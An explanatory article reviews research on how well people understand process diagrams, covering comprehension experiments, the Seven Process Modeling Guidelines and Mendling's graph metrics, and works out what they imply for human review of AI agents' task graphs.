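# Understandability metrics and modeling guidelines for process diagrams, and what they imply for reviewing AI task graphs

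## What process diagrams show and how understanding is tested

A process diagram, which researchers call a process model, is a graph that shows which tasks a piece of work contains, which tasks must wait for others, and where the work branches and rejoins. Companies use these diagrams to agree on how to handle an order or an insurance claim, and developers build software from them. Since about 2006, researchers have measured which properties of these diagrams are associated with misreadings and logical flaws, and have turned the findings into rules for drawing them. The findings now matter for AI agents too, because an agent that plans a long job often produces a graph of tasks, and a person may have to approve that graph or check the work against it.

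### A small example

An office that refunds employees' expenses might draw its work like this:

```
start → Register → XOR → AND ─┬→ Receipts ─┬→ AND → XOR ─┬→ Pay ────┬→ XOR → end
                    ↑         └→ Budget ───┘             ├→ Reject ─┘
                    └───────────── Correct ←─────────────┘
```

Six of the nodes are tasks. A clerk registers the claim, checks the receipts and checks the budget, then pays the claim, rejects it or asks the employee to correct it. The arrows, called arcs, show which nodes can follow which. The nodes marked AND or XOR are connectors, where paths split or join but nobody does any work. Start and end are events. The diagram has 13 nodes and 15 arcs, but a researcher who counts only tasks would give its size as six, so a size limit is hard to interpret without knowing which elements it covers.

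A run is one claim's passage from start to end, and each connector type allows a different set of runs. After the AND split, the clerk always does both checks, in either order or at the same time, and the claim moves on only when both are finished. At the next XOR split, the claim takes exactly one of three branches. The Correct branch leads back to the XOR join before the checks, so a claim can go through them several times. An OR connector, which the example doesn't use, allows one or more branches. The table shows what would happen if the office changed the pair of connectors around Receipts and Budget.

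| Connector pair | Checks the clerk may do on one pass | Possible combinations with *n* branches |
|---|---|---|
| AND | both | 1 |
| XOR | Receipts only, or Budget only | *n* |
| OR | Receipts only, Budget only, or both | 2ⁿ − 1 |

An OR split with five branches allows 31 combinations of active branches, and the join after it must wait for every active branch.

Most of the research uses two notations. Event-driven process chains (EPCs), common in the early studies, alternate tasks with events such as "claim registered". In Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), today's standard, connectors are drawn as diamonds and called gateways. The literature review by Figl (2017), *Comprehension of Procedural Visual Business Process Models*, also lists several experiments that used EPCs without events, leaving only tasks, arcs and connectors.

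An agent's task graph looks similar to a process diagram but usually contains less. It has an arc wherever one task needs another's result, and it normally has no cycles or connectors. A task with two incoming arcs needs both results, so every meeting point works like an AND join. Two tasks with no path between them may run at the same time. The expense diagram shows choices and repeats, but with task graphs these tend to happen outside the graph, when the agent retries a failed task or makes a new plan with a new graph. A process diagram therefore covers every permitted run, while a task graph typically covers one intended run. Research on how people read order and parallel work applies fairly directly to task graphs, but research on how they read choices and loops applies only to task graphs that contain them.

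### The questions researchers ask

In most experiments, people look at a diagram and answer closed questions about its behavior. Their comprehension score is the number or share of correct answers. The questions come in four kinds, shown here for the expense example.

| Kind | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Order | If Budget and Pay both run, does Budget finish before Pay starts? | Yes. Every path to Pay goes through the AND join. |
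| Concurrency | Can Receipts and Budget be in progress at the same time? | Yes. The AND split starts both. |
| Exclusiveness | Can Pay and Reject both run for one claim? | No. The claim ends after either of them. |
| Repetition | Can Receipts run more than once for one claim? | Yes, after each correction. |

The exclusiveness question is harder for Correct and Pay than for Reject and Pay. Correct and Pay also follow the same XOR split, but both can run for one claim if the clerk asks for a correction, repeats the checks and then pays. Figl and Laue (2011), in *Cognitive Complexity in Business Process Modeling*, included a similar question in a test of 199 business students. The two tasks were in an XOR block with a loop around it, and 76% of the students wrongly answered that they could not both occur in the same run. Figl and Laue assume that these students never looked beyond the block.

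Accuracy is one measure of understanding. The conference report *Process model comprehension* (2009) also lists the time people take and the mental effort they report, and Figl and Laue add how confident people are in their answers. These measures can disagree. Students in Figl and Laue's experiment got 83% of the concurrency questions right and only 70% of the exclusiveness questions, but rated the two kinds almost equally difficult, at 3.20 and 3.19 on a seven-point scale. *Metrics to Estimate Model Comprehension Quality* (Hermann, Tenbergen and Daun, 2022) describes four experiments, with between 55 and 238 students each, in which self-reported confidence and experience did not adequately predict performance. A reviewer's statement that a graph was easy to follow is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer understood it.

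Some researchers test what people can do after reading a diagram. In a recall test, people say what the diagram contained after it has been taken away. Problem-solving tasks require them to go beyond what the diagram shows, for instance by working out how the expense office could settle claims faster. In a cloze test, they fill in missing words in a written description of the process. The type of test can determine whether an experiment finds a difference between notations. In an experiment that Figl summarizes, Recker and Dreiling tested EPC and BPMN diagrams on 68 students who knew only EPC. They found no significant difference on closed comprehension questions, but the students who had read BPMN did better on the cloze test.

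Half of the studies in Figl's review had 70 participants or fewer, and the largest had 273. Many of the participants were students.

### Why the choice of questions changes the score

A diagram with *n* tasks allows *n*(*n* − 1) questions about order, half as many about concurrency, half as many about exclusiveness, and *n* about repetition. That makes 66 for the expense example and 1,225 for a diagram of 25 tasks. No one can answer that many in one sitting, so experimenters choose a few. The 73-student experiment covered under "Choosing connectors and limiting branches" asked eight closed questions about each 25-task diagram, less than 1% of the possible ones.

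Melcher and Seese (2008), in *Towards Validating Prediction Systems for Process Understandability*, tested how much the choice of questions affects the score. They used a diagram with only five tasks, so that they could ask every possible question, and gave 18 students either all the order and repetition questions or all the concurrency and exclusiveness questions. Then they calculated the score that each smaller set of questions would have produced. The full set of 20 order questions gave an average score of 0.478, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.293 to 0.663. About 60% of the possible two-question sets would have given a score outside that interval, compared with 1.4% of the ten-question sets. Melcher and Seese conclude that experimenters should ask a sizable share of the possible questions and pick them at random. Nine students per group is a very small sample, but the argument depends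 mainly on the questions differing in difficulty, which they clearly did.

The wording of the questions matters at least as much. In the same experiment, questions about order were by far the hardest, with a score of 0.478, against 0.878 for concurrency, 0.900 for exclusiveness and 0.933 for repetition. When Melcher and other colleagues repeated the exercise with 178 students and a 12-task diagram, order again had the lowest score. Figl and Laue found nearly the reverse, with 85% correct for order in their table (80% in their text), 83% for concurrency, 71% for repetition and 70% for exclusiveness.

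The answer options probably explain part of the reversal. Melcher and Seese let students choose whether task A finishes before task B in no run, in some runs or in every run. In their diagram A always runs and B may be skipped. The right answer was "some runs", because their definition does not count a run without B as A coming before B. None of the nine students chose it, and eight chose "every run". A student who chose "every run" because A comes first whenever B happens had understood the diagram but was marked wrong. Eight other order questions were about two tasks that can never occur in the same run, so it is hard to say what order means for them, and fewer than half of those answers were right. Figl and Laue began their order questions with the condition that both tasks run, which removes the difficulty. They also used larger diagrams and different students, so wording may not explain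 the whole reversal.

Figl and Laue acknowledge that the phrase "mutually exclusive" in their questions was ambiguous. It can mean that two tasks never run at the same moment or that they never occur in the same run. In this case the ambiguity did little visible harm, since students made no more mistakes with that wording than with the alternative. In *Measuring the Understandability of Business Process Models*, Laue and Gadatsch (2011) had already tested question wording by giving two groups drawn from 22 students differently phrased questions about the same diagram. Figl and Laue cite the ambiguities discussed there as their reason for rewording.

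Guessing also distorts test scores. If everyone who did not know the answer to a yes/no question guessed, a score of 70% would mean that only 40% knew it. Figl and Laue offered "I don't know" as an option to reduce guessing, but how much it helped is unknown. Meaningful labels can also let people answer correctly without following the arcs in the diagram. For example, most people can guess that an office checks receipts before it pays.

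All of this makes absolute scores hard to compare across experiments. It is much safer to compare scores within one experiment, where people answer the same kinds of questions about two versions of a diagram. Even then, a difference of a few points may come from the questions.

### Cognitive load

The usual explanation for misreadings is cognitive load theory. Working memory can hold only a limited amount at once, and comprehension suffers when a task demands more. The load depends on how many elements a person must consider together. In the expense diagram, a reader only has to follow the path to compare Register with Pay, but comparing Correct with Pay requires keeping both the XOR split and the loop in mind. Figl and Laue tested this by counting the levels of nested blocks between two tasks. Correct answers fell from 80.2% for the closest pairs to 64.9% at a distance of five, and people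 rated questions about distant pairs as harder. The score was back up to 79.6% at a distance of seven, but only two questions were in that group. The theory fits the general pattern, but it doesn't specify how many nodes make a diagram too large.

### Three kinds of error

Research on diagrams and on reviewing covers three different failures, and a rule that prevents one of them may do nothing about the others.

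A *drawing error* is a mistake by the person who makes the diagram. Suppose the office had put an AND join after Pay and Reject. Only one of the two runs for each claim, but the join needs both, so every claim would get stuck there. This is a deadlock, a typical formal error. Software can find it without any information about expenses, so researchers can count formal errors in large collections without involving readers, as in the study of 2,003 diagrams under "Choosing a size limit".

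A *reading error* occurs when the diagram is correct but the reader draws a wrong conclusion from it, for example that a corrected claim can never be paid. Comprehension scores measure these errors.

The remaining failure is a *missed fault*, in which the plan is wrong and the reviewer does not notice. For example, a company may require a manager's approval for large claims, but the diagram, though logically flawless, has no such task. A reviewer could answer all 66 possible questions correctly and still approve a plan that breaks the company's rules. To measure missed faults, experimenters give reviewers plans with known mistakes, often planted on purpose (seeded errors), and count how many they find. The recent studies of people checking agents' work are of this kind.

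Older frameworks for model quality make similar distinctions. As Hermann and colleagues summarize it, the framework by Krogstie and colleagues distinguishes between whether the modeler used the elements correctly, whether the modeler and reader understand the diagram the same way, and semantic quality, which is roughly how well the diagram fits the real work.

Most of the research on metrics concerns errors in drawing and reading diagrams, whereas someone who reviews an agent's plan is mainly looking for faults in it. How much accurate reading helps depends on the fault. If an agent has scheduled a payment before the budget check, the reviewer must read the order correctly to notice. If the agent has left out the approval altogether, a reviewer who knows the company's rules can find the gap from the task labels alone, but one who doesn't will miss it however well the graph is drawn. Applying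 a size limit from the older studies to agents' plans therefore assumes that people also miss more faults in graphs they find harder to read, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from comprehension scores.

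## The seven guidelines and how to apply them

Mendling, Reijers and van der Aalst (2009) proposed the best-known rules from this research in *Seven Process Modeling Guidelines (7PMG)*. They wrote for companies where people with little training may draw hundreds of diagrams in one project, and where 10% to 20% of the diagrams in a collection contain errors. They thought the existing quality frameworks were too abstract for these people, and that the existing practical tips had hardly any evidence behind them.

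### The rules and the studies behind them

Mendling and colleagues relied mainly on four studies. The first is the comprehension experiment with 73 students from three universities. The second and third searched existing diagrams for formal errors. One covered about 600 EPCs from the SAP Reference Model, a collection of diagrams of the business processes that SAP's software supports, and the other covered the 2,003 diagrams already mentioned. In the fourth study, 29 postgraduate students rated different styles of task label.

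| | Guideline | Reason given | Studies cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Use as few elements as possible. | Larger diagrams tend to be harder to understand and to contain more errors. | 73 students; both error studies |
| G2 | Minimize the routing paths per element. | Elements with many incoming and outgoing arcs make a diagram harder to understand, and such diagrams contain more errors. | 73 students; 2,003 diagrams |
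| G3 | Use one start and one end event. | Errors are more likely in diagrams with more starts and ends, and most software that runs processes needs one of each. | 2,003 diagrams; a work on workflow engines |
| G4 | Model as structured as possible. | Unstructured diagrams contain more errors, and people understand them less easily. | 73 students; 2,003 diagrams |
| G5 | Avoid OR connectors. | Diagrams with only AND and XOR contain fewer errors, and the exact meaning of an OR join is disputed. | 2,003 diagrams; a work on the meaning of EPCs |
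| G6 | Label tasks with a verb and an object. | People find "Inform complainant" less ambiguous and more useful than "Complaint analysis". | 29 raters |
| G7 | Split up a diagram with more than 50 elements. | Above that size, a diagram is more likely than not to contain an error. | 2,003 diagrams |

This evidence is uneven. Only G1, G2 and G4 cite the comprehension experiment, and it is a weak basis for G1 because all its diagrams had 25 tasks. G3, G5 and G7 rest mainly on counts of formal errors, and G6 rests on people's opinions of labels. Formal errors may be indirect evidence about understanding, if they occur because modelers lost track of their own diagrams. However, software can find these errors, and the kind of deadlock described earlier cannot occur in a task graph without cycles or choices. The error studies therefore give less support to a size limit for task graphs than the comprehension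 experiments do.

### What the rules can and cannot change

The guidelines are for choosing among diagrams that allow the same runs of a process. Mendling and colleagues state that the guidelines do not help anyone decide what belongs in a diagram. A diagram that omits a manager's required approval can therefore satisfy all seven.

The expense diagram already complies with G3, G5 and G7. Under G6, the labels "Receipts" and "Budget" would become "Check receipts" and "Check budget". G4 requires a larger change. The XOR split after the checks combines two decisions, whether to send the claim back for correction and whether to pay or reject it. The loop and the choice share this split, so they don't nest properly. The office could draw two XOR splits in a row, the first for the correction and the second for the payment. The same runs would still be possible, and no connector would have more than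 three arcs, whereas the original split has four. But the diagram would grow from 13 nodes to 14, which goes against G1.

### The complaint process, step by step

Mendling and colleagues demonstrate the rules on a Dutch government agency's EPC of its complaint handling. A complaint arrives by phone, at the desk or by letter. The agency then refers it internally or externally, or deals with it directly. They redrew the diagram as follows.

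1. Remove redundant events (G1). Because EPCs alternate tasks with events, "Complaint must be archived" came right before the archiving task and added nothing. Mendling and colleagues deleted this event and others like it.
2. Divide the busiest connector (G2). A single XOR connector with six arcs joined the three ways in which complaints arrive and also split the work into three routes. They replaced it with two connectors in a row, each with fewer arcs.
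3. Keep one start and one end (G3). The original had three starts and two ends. The new version begins with "Customer has complaint" and finishes with "Complaint closed", and these are the only events left.
4. Nest the referral branches (G4). The agency archives every referral while another task is in progress. In the original, internal and external referrals shared one archiving task, which they reached through a tangle of connectors that did not nest. The new diagram has a separate archiving task in each branch.
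5. Replace the OR join (G5). When the agency deals with a complaint directly, it always contacts the complainant and archives the complaint, and it sometimes follows up. The original brought these paths together with an OR join. In the new version, a pair of XOR connectors encloses the optional follow-up, and an AND join brings the parallel work together.
6. Relabel the tasks (G6). "Complaint to be written down with form AZ2" became "Write down complaint". Mendling and colleagues warn that shortening a label can remove information someone needs, and their new diagram keeps the form number in brackets.

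G7 did not apply because the diagram had fewer than 50 elements. It shrank from 37 elements to 31. Its behavior stayed the same under branching bisimulation, which means that at every point, each version can match whatever the other can do next. The comparison ignores steps in which nobody does any work, and it treats renamed tasks as the same task.

The diagram shrank only because the number of events fell from 15 to 2. The number of tasks rose from 13 to 15, and the number of connectors from 9 to 14. Ten of the original events were neither starts nor ends. Without them, the original would have had 27 elements, four fewer than the redrawn version. The same changes would therefore tend to enlarge a diagram in a notation that doesn't put events between tasks. Mendling and colleagues conclude that the redrawn version is easier to understand, but they did not test either version on readers.

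### When guidelines conflict

Two of the steps worked against G1, because dividing the busy connector added a node and nesting the referral branches required a second archiving task. To help modelers decide in such cases, Mendling and colleagues asked 21 professionals to rank the guidelines. Seven came from a German community of practitioners and 14 from a Dutch consultancy. On average, they had five years of experience and had created more than 50 diagrams.

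At each of two workshops, the researchers explained the guidelines and asked participants to rank them by how much they could improve understanding, from 1 for the most to 7 for the least. Ties were possible, but each person's ranks had to add up to 28. The researchers added up the ranks for each guideline, so a low total means a high priority. Structure (G4) came first with 58.5, followed by splitting up large diagrams (G7) with 73.5, few elements (G1) with 80.5, labels (G6) with 84, few routing paths (G2) with 86.5, one start and one end (G3) with 101, and avoiding OR (G5) with 104.

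A guideline that everyone ranked in the middle would have a total of 84, and G1, G6 and G2 are all within four points of that. The order of these three could easily have been different with another 21 people. Mendling and colleagues nevertheless use this order to settle the conflict between G1 and G2. Because G1 ranks higher, they advise dividing only connectors with unusually many arcs. The ranking also supports their decision to add an archiving task for the sake of structure.

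The totals measure only opinion, because nobody at the workshops answered questions about diagrams that followed or broke the rules. The participants had also just heard the researchers present the rules. They judged each rule only by how much it helps understanding, which may have put G3 and G5 at a disadvantage, since the evidence for those two is mainly about errors. Mendling and colleagues acknowledge that 21 people are a small basis and that the ranking is too coarse to settle individual cases. The participants also proposed an additional rule, which is to draw the whole diagram either left to right or top to bottom.

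### Objections and a larger rule set

In *Process Modeling Euro-Style*, an undated post on the Method and Style blog, Bruce Silver disputes several of the rules. Silver, who wrote the book *BPMN Method and Style*, accepts verb-object labels, a single start event and the removal of redundant elements, though he calls the last "kind of a motherhood statement". He rejects the top-ranked rule, strict nesting, writing that it probably does reduce errors but that only developers are willing to put up with it. He wants a hierarchy instead, so that readers can view the process at different levels of detail, with 5 to 10 tasks at each level. The redrawn complaint diagram has 15 tasks, so it would be too large for Silver even though it is well below the 50 elements of G7.

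Silver also thinks G2 is misguided. A diagram should above all show how the process works, and he expects people who are told to minimize paths to leave out the exceptions. That would misuse the rule, because a diagram without its exception paths no longer describes the same behavior. But the guidelines are meant for casual modelers, who may not notice the difference.

He objects to G3 because separate end events can show separate outcomes. The expense diagram could end in "Claim paid" and "Claim rejected" instead of joining the two branches first. It would still have 13 nodes, and a reader could see at once how a claim can end. But the XOR split before Pay and Reject would lose its matching join, which G4 requires.

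Silver points out that avoiding OR, as G5 advises, can contradict both G1 and G2 when a process allows any combination of branches. The replacement in the complaint process needed few connectors because only one path was optional. With five optional branches, the same method would take one AND pair and five XOR pairs, or 12 connectors instead of 2. It would also allow a run that skips all five branches, which an OR split does not.

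In *A Guidelines Framework for Understandable BPMN Models*, Corradini, Ferrari and colleagues (2017) agree with Silver that success and failure should have separate end events. This is one of 50 guidelines that they consolidated from about 100, collected from 89 sources. Of the 50, 16 concern the use of BPMN symbols, 14 labels, 8 appearance, 3 recurring patterns and 9 general matters. In a worked example about changes to EU research grants, they kept three end events to make the outcomes clear, even though this broke their rule on balanced connectors. They chose not to rank the guidelines because they had no clear evidence for an order and thought that each rule's importance depends on the field.

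Mendling and colleagues set a size limit of 31 elements, but the accompanying formula counts only tasks and connectors. By that count, the complaint diagram grew from 22 elements to 29 when they redrew it. The new version is smaller only if events are also counted.

Corradini and colleagues also wrote a program, BEBoP, that checks 34 of the guidelines, some of them only in part. They ran it on 11,294 BPMN diagrams from a public repository. Every diagram broke at least five guidelines, and the average was around eight. On average, diagrams with 5 to 15 elements broke 13% of the guidelines, and those with 101 to 150 elements broke 38%. Part of this increase is to be expected, because larger diagrams have more places where something can go wrong and those far above the size limit automatically break that guideline. The figures show how often modelers break the guidelines, but they don't show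 that readers understood those diagrams less well.

### Which rules have experimental support

Three literature reviews compare the advice with experiments. Figl covers 40 studies that measured comprehension and 7 that measured only preferences or perceived difficulty, and rates the evidence for each of the 147 variables they tested. Dikici, Turetken and Demirors (2018), in *Factors influencing the understandability of process models*, analyzed 45 experimental papers and grouped what those papers tested into 20 factors, 12 about the diagram and 8 about the reader. Nineteen of the factors had a significant effect in at least one paper, but a factor can meet that standard even if most experiments on it find no significant effect.

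In *A systematic literature review of process modeling guidelines and their empirical support*, Avila, dos Santos and colleagues (2020) went through 793 articles and found 45 guidelines, for which they report evidence on both comprehension and errors. An earlier version of the review, *Process Modeling Guidelines* (Avila, 2018), rates each guideline. The table compares the ratings for the seven guidelines with the professionals' ranking and with findings from the other reviews.

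| Guideline | Rank by professionals | Highest rating in Avila's 2018 review | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 Few elements | 3 | Strong | Two large studies found lower scores for larger diagrams. A small one, whose diagrams may have varied too little in size, found no effect. |
| G2 Few routing paths | 5 | Strong for connectors, weak for elements in general | Several studies linked a higher average connector degree to lower comprehension. Results for the highest degree in a diagram are mixed. |
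| G3 One start, one end | 6 | Strong for one start, moderate for one end | Later guidelines by Mendling and other colleagues allow two. |
| G4 Structured | 1 | Moderate | In one experiment, structuring raised scores for two diagrams and lowered them for two others. |
| G5 No OR | 7 | Moderate | The number of OR joins had no significant effect in the 73-student experiment. |
| G6 Verb-object labels | 4 | Weak | The support comes from ratings and not from comprehension scores. |
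| G7 Split above 50 | 2 | Strong in the table, at best moderate in the text | Readers did better with undivided diagrams on questions about a single part. |

Professionals ranked structuring the diagram (G4) first and splitting large diagrams (G7) second, but experiments conflict on whether structure helps, and the benefit of splitting is also disputed. They ranked limiting the arcs at each connector (G2) only fifth, though it has some of the most consistent evidence. Someone who has to choose between G2 and G4 therefore has little reason to follow the ranking automatically. The evidence does not show that readers benefit from structuring a diagram when doing so requires duplicating tasks or adding many connectors.

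It is easy to read too much into these ratings. Avila calls evidence "strong" when an effect was significant in every test that a study reported, and the table gives the highest rating that any study earned. One consistent study can therefore outweigh several that found no effect. This is how splitting up a diagram can be rated strong even though the text describes strong evidence for undivided diagrams. The ratings also don't show how large an effect is. Figl wanted to combine the results statistically but couldn't, because many papers reported too little data to calculate effect sizes.

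Mendling and colleagues write that the number of OR joins correlated negatively with understanding among the 73 students, but Figl reports that the effect in the same experiment was not significant. Both can be true, since a negative correlation may still be small enough to arise by chance. The case for G5 therefore rests mostly on formal errors and the unclear meaning of OR joins.

Most of these experiments test one property at a time, while a modeler who follows the guidelines changes several at once. Figl describes one experiment that tested a whole set of rules. Heggset and colleagues gave 18 students and employees diagrams from before and after a revision. Comprehension improved, but the revision followed a guideline other than these seven, with more than 20 steps, so it is impossible to tell which steps helped. Dikici and colleagues list only one experiment on guidelines. It compared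 three sets of rules for use case models, which describe how people use a system, and none of the sets was the seven guidelines. The 139 students understood some of the resulting models better than others, so the choice of rules can matter.

People also have to be able to follow the guidelines. Avila condensed the 45 guidelines into 20 and asked 13 people to draw process diagrams with and without them. The participants found the guidelines useful but difficult to understand and apply. This is less of a problem for an agent's task graph, because a program can count the elements and arcs and flag vague labels before a reviewer sees the graph. Redrawing the graph automatically needs more care. Suppose task C uses the results of A and B, and B uses the result of A. Deleting the arc from A to C would not change the order of the tasks, since C must wait for B anyway, but the reviewer could no longer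 see that C uses A's result.

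## Calculating the metrics

A program that checks graphs against the guidelines needs exact definitions. "Few routing paths" could mean few arcs in total, few arcs per node, or few arcs at the busiest connector. *Metrics for Process Models* (Mendling, 2008) defines 28 metrics. Fifteen measure size, mostly by counting nodes of a particular type. The other 13 measure how densely the nodes are connected, how paths divide and rejoin, and how much of the work repeats or runs in parallel.

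### The loan-request diagram

Mendling demonstrates the metrics on an EPC by Nüttgens and Rump that shows how a bank handles a loan request. The bank records the request and assesses the risk. If the result is negative, the bank checks the client, then either repeats the assessment or rejects the request. Otherwise it sets up a contract, and for a new client it also analyzes the client's requirements. In the listing below, tasks begin with a capital letter and events with a lowercase letter, and connectors of the same type are numbered.

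```
requested → Record → recorded → XOR1 → Assess risk → XOR2
XOR2 → risk negative → Check client → XOR3
XOR3 → client positive → XOR1
XOR3 → client negative → Reject → rejected
XOR2 → XOR4
XOR4 → AND1
XOR4 → XOR5
AND1 → client new → Analyze needs → needs analyzed → OR
AND1 → XOR5
XOR5 → risk positive → Set up contract → contract set up → AND2
AND2 → Sign contract → completed
AND2 → OR → Offer products
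```

The diagram has 27 nodes (8 tasks, 11 events and 8 connectors) and 29 arcs. Mendling counts "Offer products" as a task, although it is a link to another diagram.

In the table, *N* is the number of nodes and *A* is the number of arcs. For a connector, the degree *d* is the total number of its arcs, and *b* is the number of its branches, which are the outgoing arcs of a split or the incoming arcs of a join.

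| Metric | In words | Formula | Loan request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | number of nodes | *N* | 27 |
| Diameter | arcs on the longest path from a start to an end | longest path | 14 |
| Density | arcs as a share of all possible arcs | *A* / (*N*(*N* − 1)) | 0.041 |
| Arcs per node | also called the coefficient of connectivity | *A* / *N* | 1.074 |
| Average connector degree | mean number of arcs at a connector | Σ*d* / number of connectors | 3 |
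| Maximum connector degree | arcs at the busiest connector | max *d* | 3 |
| Separability | share of nodes whose removal breaks the graph apart | cut vertices / (*N* − 2) | 0.440 |
| Sequentiality | share of arcs that touch no connector | such arcs / *A* | 0.345 |
| Structuredness | share of nodes that disappear when software simplifies the graph | 1 − nodes left / *N* | 0.556 |
| Depth | deepest nesting of any node | max of min(in-depth, out-depth) | 1 |
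| Connector mismatch | gap between split and join branches, added up over the three types | Σ abs(split *b* − join *b*) | 8 |
| Connector heterogeneity | how evenly the three connector types are mixed | −Σ *p* log₃ *p* | 0.819 |
| Control-flow complexity | possible outcomes of each split, added up | XOR: *b*; OR: 2ᵇ − 1; AND: 1 | 8 |
| Cyclicity | share of nodes on a cycle | such nodes / *N* | 0.259 |
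| Token splits | extra parallel branches opened by AND and OR splits | Σ(*b* − 1) | 2 |

### Working through the values

The longest path visits no node twice. In the loan request, it goes from "requested" through XOR1, XOR2, XOR4, AND1, XOR5 and AND2 to "completed". It has 14 arcs and therefore 15 nodes, although Mendling's text gives 14 nodes. Density is the number of arcs divided by the maximum possible number. With 27 nodes, there can be at most 27 × 26 = 702 arcs, one from each node to every other, so the density is 29/702 = 0.041. (Mendling's table has 0.040, which comes from dividing by 27² instead.) Every connector has exactly three arcs, so the average and maximum connector degrees are both 3.

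Separability depends on cut vertices, which are nodes whose removal disconnects the graph. Record is a cut vertex because "requested" has no other link to the rest. Assess risk is not one, because the loop still connects XOR1 to XOR2 if arrow direction is ignored. The eleven cut vertices are Record, "recorded", XOR1, XOR2, XOR3, XOR4, "client negative", Reject, AND2, Sign contract and OR. The formula subtracts two from *N* because a start or an end can never be a cut vertex. The loan request has one start and three ends, so its separability could not reach 1.

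Ten of the 29 arcs connect tasks and events directly, such as the one from Record to "recorded", so sequentiality is 10/29. Mendling drew two ten-node diagrams that show how this metric differs from separability. Both have a sequentiality of 0.40, but separability is 0.25 in the diagram whose sequences lie on alternative branches and 0.75 in the one whose sequences lie before and after the branching.

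To calculate structuredness, software repeatedly deletes any node with one incoming and one outgoing arc, and replaces a split and its matching join with a single arc when nothing is left between them. Similar rules cover loops and extra starts and ends. A fully structured diagram shrinks to a start and an end, for which Mendling sets the value to 1. In the loan request, only the first rule applies. It deletes the 15 tasks and events in the middle of the diagram and leaves 12 nodes (eight connectors, one start and three ends), so structuredness is 1 − 12/27 = 0.556. Mendling's book prints the calculation as "1 − 15/27", which equals 0.444 and doesn't match the table.

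A node's depth is the smaller of its in-depth and out-depth. The in-depth is the highest count on any path from the start to the node, adding one after each split and subtracting one at each join. The out-depth is calculated the same way, working backward from the ends. "Client new" comes after three splits (XOR2, XOR4 and AND1) but has only one join after it, so its depth is 1. No other node is deeper. The method does not count loops as nesting, because a loop begins with a join and ends with a split.

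Connector mismatch has the least settled definition. Counting branches gives the published value of 8: 4 for AND, which has two splits and no join, 2 for XOR and 2 for OR. Mendling's formula uses the degree *d*, which would give 12 if all three arcs of each connector were counted. In *Understanding the Occurrence of Errors in Process Models based on Metrics*, Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst describe the mismatch as input arcs minus output arcs, which would make it 4.

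Heterogeneity is the entropy of the connector types, which measures how mixed they are. Five of the eight connectors are XOR, two are AND and one is OR, so the shares *p* are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Their contributions to the sum are 0.267, 0.315 and 0.237. The result ranges from 0, when all connectors have the same type, to 1, when the three types are equally common. The maximum is 1 because the logarithm has base 3.

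*Complexity Metrics for Workflow Nets* (Lassen and van der Aalst, 2008) explains a split's weight in control-flow complexity as the number of different states that can follow the split, which is the number of branch combinations given earlier for its connector type. The loan request has three XOR splits and two AND splits, so its value is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. Mendling's table lists the AND connectors as joins, but this value and the token split value of two are correct only if they are splits. An OR split with ten branches would add 1,023. Control-flow complexity averages 383 across Mendling's 2,003 diagrams, with a standard deviation of 8,849, but averages 7 across the 83 diagrams from consulting companies. A few OR splits with many branches probably account for most of the difference, so the overall average is a poor guide to a typical diagram.

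Cyclicity is 7/27 because the loop contains XOR1, Assess risk, XOR2, "risk negative", Check client, XOR3 and "client positive". One large loop and several nested loops can have the same value. Mendling and Neumann's *Error Metrics for Business Process Models* proposes six metrics for predicting formal errors: size, separability, sequentiality, structuredness, cyclicity and token splits.

Other metrics combine several of these properties. Cross-connectivity, by Vanderfeesten and colleagues, measures how strongly pairs of nodes are linked. Tasks and AND connectors have a weight of 1, an XOR connector has a weight of 1/*d*, and an OR connector has a weight in between. An arc's strength is the product of the weights at its two ends, and a path's strength is the product of its arcs' strengths. The metric averages the strength of the strongest path over all ordered pairs of nodes, counting pairs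 with no path as zero. Gruhn and Laue adapted another metric, cognitive weights, from software engineering. It gives each structure a fixed weight, which is 1 for a sequence and higher for choices and parallel work, and adds up the weights.

### From a task graph to a process diagram

The arcs of a task graph imply the connectors it leaves out: an AND join before any task with several incoming arcs, as noted earlier, and an AND split after any task with several outgoing arcs. To make the graph comparable with a process diagram, a program can draw these connectors in three steps:

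1. If several tasks have no predecessor, add a start node with an arc to each of them. If several have no successor, add an end node in the same way.
2. After each node with several outgoing arcs, insert an AND split.
3. Before each node with several incoming arcs, insert an AND join.

Suppose an agent plans to recommend a supplier. It could check the budget as soon as it has the prices, or compare the offers first and then keep only those the company can afford.

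| Task | Early budget check: waits for | Late budget check: waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Find suppliers | nothing | nothing |
| Get prices | Find suppliers | Find suppliers |
| Get reviews | Find suppliers | Find suppliers |
| Get delivery times | Find suppliers | Find suppliers |
| Compare offers | the three "Get" tasks | the three "Get" tasks |
| Check budget | Get prices | Compare offers |
| Recommend supplier | Compare offers, Check budget | Check budget |

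The plan with the early check has nine arcs. "Find suppliers" and "Get prices" each need an AND split, and "Compare offers" and "Recommend supplier" each need an AND join. Each of these four connectors adds one node and one arc. The plan with the late check has eight arcs and needs only one split and one join.

| Metric | Early check, tasks only | Early check, connectors drawn | Late check, tasks only | Late check, connectors drawn |
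|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Arcs | 9 | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Diameter | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Density | 0.214 | 0.118 | 0.190 | 0.139 |
| Arcs per node | 1.286 | 1.182 | 1.143 | 1.111 |
| Average connector degree | none | 3.5 | none | 4 |
| Separability | 0 | 0.222 | 0.400 | 0.571 |
| Sequentiality | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |
| Structuredness | none | 0.455 | none | 1 |
| Control-flow complexity | none | 2 | none | 1 |
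| Token splits | none | 3 | none | 2 |

Some metrics are uninformative for a task graph. Heterogeneity is always 0 because all connectors are AND, and cyclicity is 0 unless the agent draws its retries as loops. Sequentiality is always 1 if the connectors are not drawn, since every arc then runs from task to task. Control-flow complexity only counts the nodes where work branches, so a task with ten successors adds the same amount as a task with two.

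The token splits metric also simplifies. It counts each task's outgoing arcs beyond the first, and every task except the end tasks has at least one outgoing arc, so it equals *A* − *N* plus the number of end tasks. For the early check, that is 9 − 7 + 1 = 3. Lassen and van der Aalst define McCabe's cyclomatic number, an older software metric, as *A* − *N* plus the number of connected parts, so it has the same value for a connected graph with a single end task. Drawing the connectors doesn't change either number, because it adds as many arcs as nodes.

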